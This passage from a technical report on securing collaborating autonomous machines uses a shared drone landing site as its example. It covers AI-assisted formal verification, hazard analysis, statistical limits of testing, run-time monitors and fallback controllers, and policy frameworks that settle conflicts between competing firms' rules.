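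### Whether cheaper component proofs help the whole

Proofs about ordinary software became much easier to produce in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude wrote proofs that the compiled test programs exit normally on every allowed input, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes, and the work took a few weeks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proof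 code at a billion lines.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Other researchers have since applied the approach to more common hardware. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof covering everything a Linux process does while running one program on an x86 processor.

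Such proofs help protect a combination of systems against attacks that start with a flaw in one component. If a drone's radio software mishandles an overlong message, an adversary may take over the drone and use it against the rest of the group. Proving that the software has no such flaw makes it more reasonable to assume that at most a certain number of members are compromised, and supports the claim that each machine does what its contract guarantees.

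Other failures would remain. The crash between firm A's and firm B's drones and the leak from McCullough's parity counters involved no software error, and a no-crash proof would not have closed the channel that agents used in the July 2026 incident.

Suppose each of ten components has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, their interactions have a 5 per cent chance of containing one, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 14 per cent. Cutting each component's chance to 0.1 per cent reduces the total to about 6 per cent, and even perfect components would leave it at 5 per cent.

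Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this view, but the landing contracts example supports it. An AI model could prove that both drones follow those contracts, and the drones would still crash. Making proofs easier to produce would help more if engineers also used them on models of the whole site, including drones that send false information. Tolmach and Klaus report some evidence for this. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude express a software toolkit in formal languages, which led to 16 sets of fixes, including some for race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which parts of a program run.

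### Looking for dangerous interactions

People still have to identify the interactions that a model should include, and hazard analysis is a structured way to look for them. In *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, Kaloudi and Li compared four methods that cover both accidents and attacks, using a drone swarm as their example. The table shows their judgment of how well each method handles five sources of emergent risk.

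| Method | Interactions between parts | Feedback | Uncertainty | Unevenly shared information | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA-SafeSec | Thoroughly | Thoroughly | Not at all | Not at all | Partly |
| FMVEA | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Partly |
| Bayesian network | Not at all | Not at all | Thoroughly | Partly | Partly |
| Unified framework | Not at all | Not at all | Thoroughly | Partly | Partly |

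FMVEA lists the ways each component can fail or be attacked, so it misses problems that arise between components. A Bayesian network calculates how likely causes and effects are, but the analyst has to rebuild it when the system changes. The unified framework combines event and attack trees with an uncertainty assessment.

An analyst using STPA-SafeSec starts from the losses that people want to prevent and asks how each control action could contribute to them. At the landing site, one loss is a collision on the pad and one control action is granting a clearance. A clearance would be dangerous if the pad were occupied, for example, so the analyst asks how the controller could grant one then. One possibility is that a drone has falsely reported leaving. This analysis would expose the gap in the landing contracts before anyone wrote a formal model.

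No method in the comparison covers attackers thoroughly. STPA-SafeSec is mainly used to find a system's weaknesses and provides little detail on how an attacker would exploit them, while methods based on probability may leave out unlikely conditions that a stealthy attacker would create. STPA-SafeSec also does not account for neural networks whose workings the analyst cannot see. Kaloudi and Li suggest using the methods together. They based their ratings on published research and did not measure how many real problems each method finds.

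### What test results establish

Tests can use the real machines, including learned components that nobody can model well. Engineers often simulate dangerous situations first, but a simulator is also a model and will omit any interaction its designers overlooked.

The more tests a system passes without a failure, the lower its plausible failure rate. If each run has a probability *p* of violating a rule, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 runs without a violation, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a site with 200 landings a day would have a violation every five days on average.

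Showing that failures are rare takes far more testing. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Testers would need about three million accident-free hours to establish this at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than three years to log those hours, and until then an unverified system would be on the roads.

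The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each run 100 times with almost identical results, they provide little more evidence than 30 runs, for which the limit is about 9.5 per cent.

Repeated tests can reveal leaks that no single run would show, such as the drones' 90 per cent preference for the nearest approach. Over 30 flights, a tester who guessed the district from the direction of arrival would be right about 27 times, compared with about 10 if the two were unrelated. However, the tester would make this comparison only if they already suspected that direction matters.

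Failure rates are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an adversary chooses the conditions. A fault that occurs in one landing in a million will occur every time an attacker recreates the conditions for it. Attack testing therefore searches for the worst case. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers may fail to find one only because they tried the wrong method. PoseGuard, for example, would have looked much stronger if its developers had not also tried the simpler attack.

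Finally, the limit on the failure rate holds only while the system and its surroundings behave as they did in the tests. If the drones retrain every night and make 200 flights a day, each version of their software completes at most 200 flights, so even with no failures, the limit for that version cannot fall below about 1.5 per cent.

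## What a run-time monitor can enforce

When drones retrain every night, no version of their software flies long enough for tests to establish much about it. A run-time monitor avoids this problem by checking the run in progress, whichever version produces it. Some monitors only report violations, while others enforce a rule by blocking, changing or replacing actions before they take effect.

### Security automata

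*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses mechanisms that watch a system's steps and halt it just before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems work this way. These mechanisms have only the steps so far to go on, which restricts the rules they can enforce:

1. They must judge each run by itself, because they have no access to other runs.
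2. They cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the run might end first.
3. They must detect every violation after a finite number of steps.

A rule that fits these restrictions is a safety property. Halting a system therefore cannot enforce a liveness property, such as the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer.

Schneider represents such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a current state and a list of allowed steps for each state. If the system's next step is on the current state's list, the step goes ahead and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise the monitor halts the system.

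Three states are enough for the rule that drone A may land only with a current clearance:

- From "no clearance", a grant leads to "cleared". The drone may not land.
- From "cleared", a withdrawal or expiry leads back to "no clearance", and a landing leads to "on the pad".
- From "on the pad", a departure leads to "no clearance".

The table follows the automaton through a short trace.

| Step | Event | State before | State after |
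|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller grants a clearance | No clearance | Cleared |
| 2 | Drone A lands | Cleared | On the pad |
| 3 | Drone A leaves | On the pad | No clearance |
| 4 | Controller grants a clearance | No clearance | Cleared |
| 5 | Controller withdraws it | Cleared | No clearance |
| 6 | Drone A tries to land | No clearance | Halted |

The automaton works no matter how the drone has learned to fly, but only if the monitor detects every landing. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and a rule about sending has to cover them all. For the drone, "landing" would have to include an automatic descent when the battery runs low. The drone's own software must also be unable to alter the automaton, or an adversary who took over the drone could change "no clearance" to "cleared".

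A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it does not control the events that violate them. For example, a 120-second limit on the wait for an answer is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the controller. If the limit were 120 steps of the controller's program, halting the program would prevent the violation, although the firm would still not get its answer.

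Basin (2012) refines Schneider's setting by separating actions that a monitor can block, such as a grant, from events it can only observe, such as a gust of wind. A monitor that does not alter acceptable runs can enforce a rule only if events it cannot block never turn an acceptable run into a violation.

### Edit automata

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) proposed monitors that can also suppress a system's actions or insert new ones. Their later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, works out what such monitors can enforce on programs that may run for ever. It requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of runs that already obey the rule. The transparency requirement excludes monitors that satisfy the rule by blocking everything.

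Suppose firm A's booking program must pay for every landing slot it reserves. Between a reservation and its payment, the run violates the rule. A monitor that can only halt the program must either block the reservation, which also prevents bookings that would have been paid for, or allow it and risk that the payment never comes. An edit automaton can hold the reservation back while signalling to the program that the reservation succeeded. If the program then pays, the monitor releases both actions. Otherwise the site never receives the reservation.

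This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far is acceptable, and the monitor can release the held actions at those points. Doing nothing must also be acceptable, and the monitor must be able to decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. Under these conditions, edit automata can enforce every safety property and some liveness properties.

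A run-time monitor cannot, in general, enforce the rule that a program must eventually release every pad it reserves. With one pad, the monitor can hold back the program's actions until the program releases the pad. With two, the reservations may overlap so that the program always holds at least one pad, and the monitor can never let the actions through.

Holding an action back also fails when the action needs a response from outside. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. A landing request has the same problem, because the drone needs the controller's answer before it can continue. A monitor also cannot delay an action whose effect depends on its timing, or insert a message that needs a secret key it does not have. Edit automata are therefore more useful for a booking program than for a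 drone in flight.

### Checking secrecy by comparing runs

Secrecy is a hyperproperty, so a single run cannot show whether a program keeps its secrets, and neither kind of automaton can enforce secrecy exactly. Schneider notes that monitors can instead enforce a stricter rule on single runs. For example, they might stop a program from sending anything after it has read a secret file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

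A monitor can look for leaks by storing runs and comparing them. Two runs with the same public inputs but different visible outputs violate observational determinism. Finding no such pair doesn't prove that the system satisfies the property, because a later run may still reveal a leak. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 499,500 after 1,000 runs, although grouping runs by their public inputs reduces the work.

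Stored runs are even less help with generalised noninterference, which requires a third run to exist for every pair of runs. Without further knowledge of the system, no finite record can show whether the property holds, because a later flight might supply a missing third run or create a new pair that lacks one.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, add that knowledge through a generator, a program that constructs runs for the monitor to compare with those it has observed. They tested this on a simulated robot that crossed a 10-by-10 grid to a secret target. An observer could tell which area of the grid the robot was in, but not which cell. The robot had to pass through the areas on a public list, and the monitor checked whether the robot's path revealed the target.

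Using only stored runs, the monitor sometimes needed hundreds to find a leak, and in many cases it had found none when it stopped at 2,048. It never found one when the public list had more than nine areas. When a generator sampled other runs with the same public list, the monitor usually found the leak after observing one or two runs.

Chalupa and colleagues also checked generalised noninterference on 30 C and C++ programs, using 200 observed runs of each. Their generator searched for each missing third run using symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths without fixing its inputs. Without the generator, the monitor wrongly reported violations in at least seven programs. The search often saved time because the monitor no longer had to look through all the stored runs, but on one program it increased the time from about 8 seconds to 25.

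Firm A could use a generator to replay each flight plan with other addresses before take-off. Drones that always use the nearest approach would fail this check on their first flight. The generator has to match the drones' current software, so the firm must update it whenever the drones learn. A check for generalised noninterference may miss a leak if the generator produces runs that the drones could not, and may raise false alarms if it omits runs that they could.

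### Secure multi-execution

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposes preventing leaks from the start by running one copy of a program for each secrecy level. Each copy receives the real inputs at its own level and below, and default values in place of more secret inputs. It can produce outputs only at its own level.

Devriese and Piessens illustrate this with a malicious script on a webmail page. The script adds the text of an email to the web address of an image, so whoever hosts the image receives the text. Under secure multi-execution, only the secret copy of the script has the email, and that copy cannot request the image. The public copy can request it, but with the value "undefined" in place of the email's text.

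Firm A could run two copies of its route planner. The public copy would receive a dummy address and choose the approach to the pad, while the private copy would receive the real address and plan the delivery. The approach would then not depend on the real address, provided that the public copy had not learned from records of real addresses. But the two copies share one drone, which might have to fly round the site to reach the chosen approach, and anyone who saw the detour could still learn where the drone had been.

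The method protects any program without anyone inspecting its code. It also prevents leaks through timing if the public copy never waits for the secret one. It preserves the behaviour of programs that were already secure, with some conditions on how they terminate, but may silently change the behaviour of insecure ones. *Secure Multi-Execution*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, refines the method. Chalupa and colleagues describe their own version, which can detect a leak because it compares the copies' public outputs.

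With two levels, multi-execution roughly doubles the running time but uses little extra memory if the copies run one after the other. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory. When Devriese and Piessens tested a modified JavaScript engine on Google's V8 benchmarks, some programs ran faster than normal. This can happen when one copy makes progress while another waits for slow input or output.

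Running time becomes a serious problem when many parties have secrets. If any combination of firms can share data, each combination needs its own level. Three firms have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Algehed and Flanagan (2020) proved in *Transparent IFC Enforcement* that, in general, running time must grow exponentially with the number of parties for any mechanism that treats the program as a black box, guarantees noninterference and leaves secure programs unchanged.

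The arrangement of levels matters as much as the number of parties. Ten levels in strict order, from public to most secret, need only ten copies. *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2021) studies ways to speed up multi-execution by translating a slow arrangement into a faster one. At the landing site, firm A might need only two levels for its own planner, one for what outsiders can observe and one for everything else.

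### Fallback controllers

Halting a program is usually safe, but halting a drone's flight software makes the drone fall. A monitor for a physical machine therefore has to replace a dangerous action with a safe one. This is sometimes easy. For example, the proof that two drones' speed errors stay within bounds depends on their reaction strengths staying at or below 0.9, and a monitor can enforce this by capping every reaction strength the drones learn.

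In other cases the monitor has to take over the flight, which engineers call run-time assurance. A complex main controller, which may include learned parts, normally flies the drone. Engineers verify that a simpler fallback controller can bring the drone to a hover or land it from every state in some set. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the drone leaves that set.

Suppose drone A is flying towards another drone that is hovering above the pad. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the delay between detecting the danger and starting to brake, *b* the braking rate and *m* the gap that must remain. If drone A holds its speed during the delay, the latest safe switching distance is

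*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *m*.

The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 4 m/s² and a remaining gap of 5 metres.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Latest switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 3 m | 4.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 12 m/s | 6 m | 18 m | 29 m |
| 24 m/s | 12 m | 72 m | 89 m |

A compromised main controller could accelerate during the delay. Allowing for an acceleration of 3 m/s² from 12 m/s raises the switching distance from 29 to about 34 metres. A monitor that measures the distance only once a second has to allow for at least another 12 metres.

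An adversary who can lengthen the delay, for example by jamming the link that carries the position data, can also make the calculation wrong. If the monitor switches at 29 metres but braking starts two seconds later, drone A has only 5 metres left and hits the other drone at about 10 m/s.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends enforcement to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. The enforcer predicts how the system will move between observations and can insert a command before the next one. In a simulation, a car with a faulty cruise controller followed another car travelling at a constant 50 km/h. The rule required a gap of more than 10 metres, and the enforcer used wider limits to decide when the following car could accelerate or cruise.

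| Time | Gap | Faulty controller's command | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | Accelerate | Delays the command |
| 1.29 s | 100.0 m | None | Releases the delayed command |
| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | None | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | Accelerate | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

The gap eventually fell below 10 metres without the enforcer, but was still about 56 metres after 15 seconds with it. The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event, which is short compared with the one second between observations. These results come from one simulated scenario with simple equations of motion, and the method applies only to classes of hybrid system whose reachable states can be computed.

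Sarwar and colleagues set their limits with a formula for the highest safe speed *v*, *v*² = *u*² + 2*b*(*d* − *s*), where *u* is the front car's speed, *b* the braking deceleration, *d* the current gap and *s* the minimum gap. At 120 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², the formula requires a gap of about 87 metres. That is enough even if the front car brakes equally hard to a standstill, but only if the car behind starts braking at the same instant. A half-second delay adds about 17 metres to the gap needed.

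A rule is enforceable only if a safe action always exists. Sarwar and colleagues require that every acceptable state have some action that leads to an acceptable state. This is too weak as written, because their model always allows the car to carry on as before, and that action leads from any acceptable state back to itself. A car 11 metres behind another and closing at 20 m/s is still in an acceptable state, but no action can keep it safe. The requirement has to be that, from every acceptable state, some course of action keeps the car safe from then on.

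The fallback also has to work whatever triggered it. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022) built monitors for a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility, working from a diagram of the attacks and faults that could lead to radiation damage. The monitors detect problems but do not handle recovery. Cardoso and colleagues also note that run-time events alone cannot identify an attack, because faulty hardware or software may produce the same events. If a drone loses its satellite position, for example, the monitor may be unable to tell a broken receiver from jamming, so the fallback should not depend on satellite data.

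According to *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022), current safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with aircraft autopilots. A person can hardly take over in the half-second drone A has.

Fallbacks that are safe on their own can conflict. If a radio failure makes both firms' drones land on the nearest pad, they will head for the same pad. An adversary could cause this by jamming the radio. Engineers therefore need to verify the fallbacks together, including the case where every drone switches to its fallback at once.

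### Monitoring across several machines

Schneider observes that a machine can enforce a rule by itself if every event in the rule happens on that machine. This reduces communication and requires trust in only that machine. Several such monitors together enforce all of their separate rules, but following those rules may not guarantee the joint rule that people want.

Suppose drones A and B each carry the clearance automaton, and a faulty controller clears both.

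| Time | Event on drone A | Event on drone B | Drones on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives a clearance | – | 0 |
| 2 | – | Receives a clearance | 0 |
| 3 | Lands | – | 1 |
| 4 | – | Lands | 2 |

Each monitor reports that its drone obeyed the rule, yet two drones are on the pad. A more sophisticated automaton observing only the same local events would not help. Drone A's record would be the same if drone B had never come, so any monitor that stopped drone A here would also stop it when the pad was free. The monitors have to exchange information or use a sensor that covers both drones.

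A central monitor can combine the records, but delayed messages can cause it to make wrong decisions. A late message that drone A has left the pad only makes drone B wait longer than necessary, but a late message that A has landed may lead the monitor to let B land on top of it. A safer design treats the pad as occupied from the moment a drone receives permission to land until the monitor confirms its departure, so that a lost message causes a delay instead of a crash.

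Clock errors cause a similar problem. Suppose drone A records leaving at 10.0 seconds and drone B records landing at 10.3, but each clock may be off by up to half a second. The true order is unknown, so a monitor that reads the records afterwards must risk either a false alarm or a missed violation. To prevent an overlap, the site can require more than one second between a recorded departure and the next recorded landing.

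Extra monitors remove the dependence on a single machine, but some of them may be compromised. Suppose three monitors, one of them compromised, vote on which drone may land, and a drone needs two votes. Requests from drones A and B arrive at almost the same time. One honest monitor receives A's request first and votes for A, while the other receives B's first and votes for B. The compromised monitor votes for both, so each drone gets two votes and both land.

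Four monitors with a threshold of three votes prevent this. Any two groups of three have at least two monitors in common, and at least one of those is honest. An honest monitor never votes for two drones at once, so the drones cannot both reach the threshold. If the honest monitors split their votes, both drones may be unable to land and have to ask again. In general, tolerating *m* compromised monitors in this way takes 3*m* + 1 monitors and a threshold of 2*m* + 1 votes, the same group size as Byzantine agreement without signatures. The calculation is misleading if all four run the same flawed software, because one attack could then compromise them all.

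Sarwar and colleagues leave enforcement across platoons and swarms to future work. Sharing records between monitors can also create a new leak. A central monitor that replayed firm A's flights with other addresses would need access to firm A's route planner, and possibly its customer data, which the firm wants to keep from firm B and the site operator.

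## Run-time security policies for collaborating machines

The clearance automaton stops drone A from landing without a clearance, but it cannot check whether the controller should have granted one. That depends on the wind, what else is waiting, and what the two firms and the site operator have agreed, all of which can change during a flight. A run-time policy framework makes such decisions while the machines operate, and lets people change the rules without rebuilding the machines.

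### The parts of a policy framework

A framework has five parts, one of which is the monitor itself:

- A policy language lets people write rules that a program can apply.
- Context data describe the current situation, such as the wind and whether the pad is free.
- A decision point applies the rules to each request and answers "permit" or "deny".
- An enforcement point, the monitor, lets the action through or blocks it.
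- A change procedure replaces the rules while the machines are in use.

Whether an action is safe can depend on its context. Hamad and Steinhorst give the example of a car that allows certain actions when parked in a workshop but not when moving.

Suppose a drone may land if the site recognises its identity, the pad is free and the wind is below 10 m/s. The table follows one request from drone A.

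| Time | Part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Enforcement point | Holds the flight software's landing command and sends the site a signed request |
| 0.2 s | Decision point | Checks the signature and finds the rules in force, version 12 |
| 0.3 s | Context data | Show an empty pad and a wind of 7 m/s |
| 0.4 s | Decision point | Permits the landing for 30 seconds, as long as the wind stays below 10 m/s |
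| 0.6 s | Enforcement point | Releases the command and keeps checking the wind and the time |
| 9.0 s | Change procedure | Announces version 13, which lowers the wind limit to 8 m/s for later requests |
| 14.0 s | Enforcement point | Records the landing, the readings and the version that allowed it |

The enforcement point has to store the permit and its conditions after the decision. Common policy engines for cloud software evaluate each request separately and keep no such record, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) points out.

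### Rules that change with time and events

Siewe (2005), in *A Compositional Framework for the Development of Secure Access Control Systems*, developed a language for policies that change while a system runs. In simplified notation, a rule that permits a landing looks like this:

pad free ∧ wind < 10 ↦ permit(drone A, pad, land).

The arrow ↦ means that the permission on the right holds whenever the condition on the left does. Other rules produce denials. A third kind combines permissions and denials, for example by allowing an action only if some rule permits it and none denies it. Conditions can also refer to the past, so a rule could withdraw a right from anyone who uses it twice within a few seconds.

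The arrow does not specify what happens when the condition is false. If no rule mentions a third firm's drones, the policy neither allows nor forbids them to land. Siewe gives an algorithm that fills such gaps, and proves that the resulting policy grants exactly the stated rights and denies everything else.

Whole policies can also be combined. The table shows some of Siewe's operators, where *P* and *Q* are policies and *w* is a condition.

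| Notation | Meaning | Possible use at the landing site |
|---|---|---|
| *t* : *P* | *P* applies for a period *t* | New rules on trial for eight hours |
| [*w*]*P* | *P* applies as long as *w* holds | Emergency rules during a fire alarm |
| ⟨*w*⟩*P* | *P* applies until *w* becomes true | Normal rules until a storm warning |
| *P* ⌢ *Q* | *P* applies, then *Q* from the next step | Day rules followed by night rules |

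Siewe defines another operator for sequences, in which the last step of *P* is also the first step of *Q*. It works only if the two policies agree on that step. If the day rules allow a landing at that step and the night rules forbid it, no system can satisfy both.

The language also covers delegation. If firm A lends its landing rights to a subcontractor, the subcontractor automatically loses them when firm A withdraws the loan, loses its own landing rights or loses the right to lend them. But if firm B has lent the subcontractor the same rights, the subcontractor can still land. An operator who wants to stop a drone from landing therefore has to check every source of the drone's rights.

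Siewe tested the language on a British Medical Association policy for patient records and on a system for setting exams. A simulation tool, SPAT, shows who may do what at each step and where information could flow. Siewe also worked with Helge Janicke and others on analysing such policies and checking them at run time.

Becker's *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* describes a language in which an action can itself change the access rules. Actions run as transactions, so either all of their changes take effect or none do. At the landing site, granting a clearance and marking the pad as reserved should form one transaction. Otherwise a second request could arrive between the two steps and also succeed.

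Results about one of these languages may not carry over to another. Khoumsi notes in *Automata-Based Study of Dynamic Access Control Policies* that researchers have no common definition of a dynamic policy.

### Policies that adapt to threats

In Siewe's language, people write every policy in advance and specify when each applies. Adaptive security goes further by letting the system adjust its own protection. *Adaptive Security and Trust Management for Autonomous Messaging Systems* (Abie, Schulz and Savola, 2022) describes one such system, GEMOM, which passes messages between programs. GEMOM monitors itself, estimates threats and learns from earlier events. It can change its settings, structure or goals, and replace compromised nodes with spares.

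Such a system needs some measure of trust. A simple one, not specific to GEMOM, is the number of accurate reports a drone has sent plus one, divided by its total number of reports plus two. A drone with 18 accurate reports and 2 false ones scores 19/22, or about 0.86. If the site accepts drones that score at least 0.8, this drone can send another false report and still be accepted, with a score of 19/23, or about 0.83. An adversary can therefore send accurate reports for weeks so that the site still trusts the drone when it sends a false report at a critical moment.

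Adaptations can also conflict. One part of a system may run more frequent identity checks because it detects a possible attack, while another cuts radio traffic to save battery power. Abie and colleagues say adaptive systems must detect and resolve such conflicts, and mention methods borrowed from economics and legal reasoning. They validated their approach through industrial case studies and assessments by users.

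### Frameworks for robots and drones

Newer frameworks apply similar ideas to physical machines. In *AEROS* (2026), each skill module on a robot declares which sensors, motors and communication channels it needs. A separate policy decides which of these it may use, so the same module can run under different rules without changes to its code. The framework can reject or weaken an action, and it logs every action it blocks.

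*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks a robot's task before it starts and monitors the robot during the task. In half of the simulated trials, the robot attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, a problem arose during the task, such as excessive speed or a person coming too close.

*Fleets Need a Context Plane* (2026) separates decisions from enforcement in a fleet of drones. Each drone sends a 180-byte description of its situation ten times a second. A central program uses these descriptions to decide which sensor data the drones should share, and a gate on each drone enforces the decision. The 42-line Python policy manages battery power and radio capacity rather than security, but a security policy could use the same arrangement.

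| Work | What the policy controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Siewe | Rights that change with time and events | Proofs about the language, two case studies and simulation |
| Becker | Actions that change the access rules | Two methods for analysing policies |
| Abie and colleagues | Protection and trust in a messaging system | Industrial case studies and user assessments |
| *AEROS* | What a robot's skill modules may use and do | A working implementation |
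| *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | Which tasks a robot may start and continue | Simulation with deliberate violations |
| *Fleets Need a Context Plane* | Which sensor data drones share | A prototype that measures data volume and processor time |

The mathematical guarantees come from work on ordinary information systems, while the work on robots and drones relies on prototypes and simulation. *AEROS* is an architecture for a single robot, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* leaves groups of robots to future work. The drones in *Fleets Need a Context Plane* all follow one policy. As a result, none of the three papers addresses a dispute between owners.

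### The TAS-S framework

TAS-S set out to develop "a run-time security policy framework for AS" (autonomous systems) and an account of how security attributes combine. Its *Annual Report 2020-2021* (2021) repeats this aim and describes early work on groups that machines can join and leave, focusing first on availability. The researchers' plan for the second year was to model members under attack and to study run-time verification for groups with incomplete specifications.

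The second annual report from TAS-S restates the aim, but the work it records is on formal specification, tools for TLA+ and robust machine learning. Its plans for the following year do not mention a policy framework. The outcomes listed in the final report, from October 2024, include surveys of specifications and of attacks on images, real arithmetic in TLA+, work on barrier certificates and several federated learning methods, but no run-time policy framework.

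Some of TAS-S's results could form part of a run-time policy system. The work on specification could help people write rules, and the navigation system that cross-checks satellite positions could supply more reliable context. TAS-S also built a drone that continuously looks for level, smooth ground where it could land in an emergency, and tested the method outdoors. A drone would need such a place if a decision point refused it permission to land at its destination. The listed outcomes do not include a decision point, a way to settle conflicts between policies or a procedure for changing them.

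### Machines with different owners

A single owner can impose one security policy on every machine, but competing owners have to agree on one. Hamad and Steinhorst expect competing collaborative systems to appear in factories too, where machines from different suppliers would bid for the same job. They think joint security agreements in such open groups can only be very limited, because some members will not accept the security levels of others. They call for a clear mechanism for reaching agreement but do not propose one.

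Any agreement starts with establishing identity. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how the security tools for ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots, divide a robot's programs into protected groups called enclaves. Each enclave relies on one authority to certify identities and another to certify permissions. Two firms could recognise each other's identity certificates and still leave permissions to the site operator. The tools can also generate a policy from the programs currently running. This is convenient, but if an adversary's program is already running, the policy may authorise it.

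Checking identities is harder when connectivity is poor. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes one scheme that doesn't need a permanently available authentication server, and another in which users and services verify each other's identities. An offline check may not detect that a certificate has been revoked.

A valid identity shows which drone is making a request, but not what software it is running. The site can check the software through remote attestation. It sends the drone a random number, and protected hardware on the drone computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it together with the number. Including the number prevents the drone from replaying an old answer. The site then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

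Firm A's drones retrain their route planner every night, so its fingerprint would change daily. A practical solution is to attest only the enforcement point, which changes rarely and can block the planner's commands. Attestation still does not show that the software is free of flaws or that the drone's sensor readings are correct.

The owners must then negotiate the rules. Suppose the site operator needs to keep flight records for at least 12 hours in case of an accident. Firm A accepts up to 24 hours and firm B up to 6. The operator and firm A could settle on anything from 12 to 24 hours, but no period suits all three. A program can detect this conflict immediately, but people have to decide whether firm B should accept a longer period, receive extra protection or use another site.

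### A conflict between two firms' policies

Suppose both firms have contributed rules for the pad. Firm A's rule denies the pad to other drones during the 60 seconds before one of its booked arrivals. Firm B's rule permits a landing when its drone has less than 60 seconds of battery power left. Drone B requests the empty pad with 45 seconds of power left, while drone A is 50 seconds away. Firm A's rule denies the request and firm B's rule permits it.

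| Precedence rule | Decision on drone B | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A denial overrides a permit | Refuse | Drone B may come down in the street |
| A permit overrides a denial | Allow | A permit would also override a denial because the pad was occupied |
| The earlier booking wins | Refuse | Drone B may come down in the street |
| An emergency overrides a booking but not an occupied pad | Allow | Firm B could fake an emergency |

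The last rule is the most sensible of the four. As a formula, it is

allowed = free ∧ permit ∧ (¬deny ∨ emergency),

where "free" means that the pad is empty and no other drone holds a clearance, and "deny" stands for firm A's booking rule. Here all four conditions on the right are true, so drone B may land. The controller marks the pad as reserved in the same transaction, and drone A has to wait or go elsewhere. If the pad were occupied, "free" would be false and drone B could not land there even in an emergency.

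Siewe's language lets different actions have different precedence rules. The site could use the emergency rule for landings and give denials precedence for access to flight records, where a refusal does not endanger anyone.

Because the firms compete, each has a reason to invent emergencies. The site could require a signed battery reading from attested hardware and charge for each emergency landing. Hamad and Steinhorst note that trustworthy data must be traceable and that someone must be accountable for them. The signature also helps with this, because firm B cannot later deny having sent the reading.

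### Stale context and late withdrawals

A correct rule can give the wrong answer if its data are out of date. A drone that reports ten times a second and flies at 12 m/s moves 1.2 metres between reports. If the next five reports are lost, it moves 7.2 metres before another arrives. The decision point should therefore check the age of every reading and reject old ones.

That check depends on accurate clocks. Hamad and Steinhorst describe attacks that delay clock-synchronisation messages without changing their contents. Encryption does not prevent these delays. If the decision point's clock is a second behind, a reading appears a second newer than it is, and the drone may be 12 metres from the position the decision point uses.

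Withdrawing a permission also takes time. Suppose someone walks onto the pad as drone A approaches at 12 m/s. The pad sensor takes 0.5 seconds to report the person, the decision point takes 0.3 seconds to withdraw the clearance, the radio takes 1.5 seconds to deliver the message and the enforcement point takes 0.2 seconds to act. In those 2.5 seconds the drone flies

12 × 2.5 = 30 metres.

The drone then needs another 18 metres to brake to a stop, as in the fallback example, so its total stopping distance at 12 m/s is 48 metres. A drone that was 40 metres from the pad when the person appeared cannot stop in time, although every part of the framework worked as designed. At 6 m/s it would need only 19.5 metres, so the policy could make drones slow down before they get close. An onboard camera that detected the person within half a second would cut the stopping distance at 12 m/s to 24 metres.

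If the withdrawal message never arrives, a 30-second clearance could allow another 360 metres of flight. Clearances that expire after two seconds unless the site renews them would reduce this to 24 metres. But an adversary could then cancel every approach by jamming the radio for just over two seconds.

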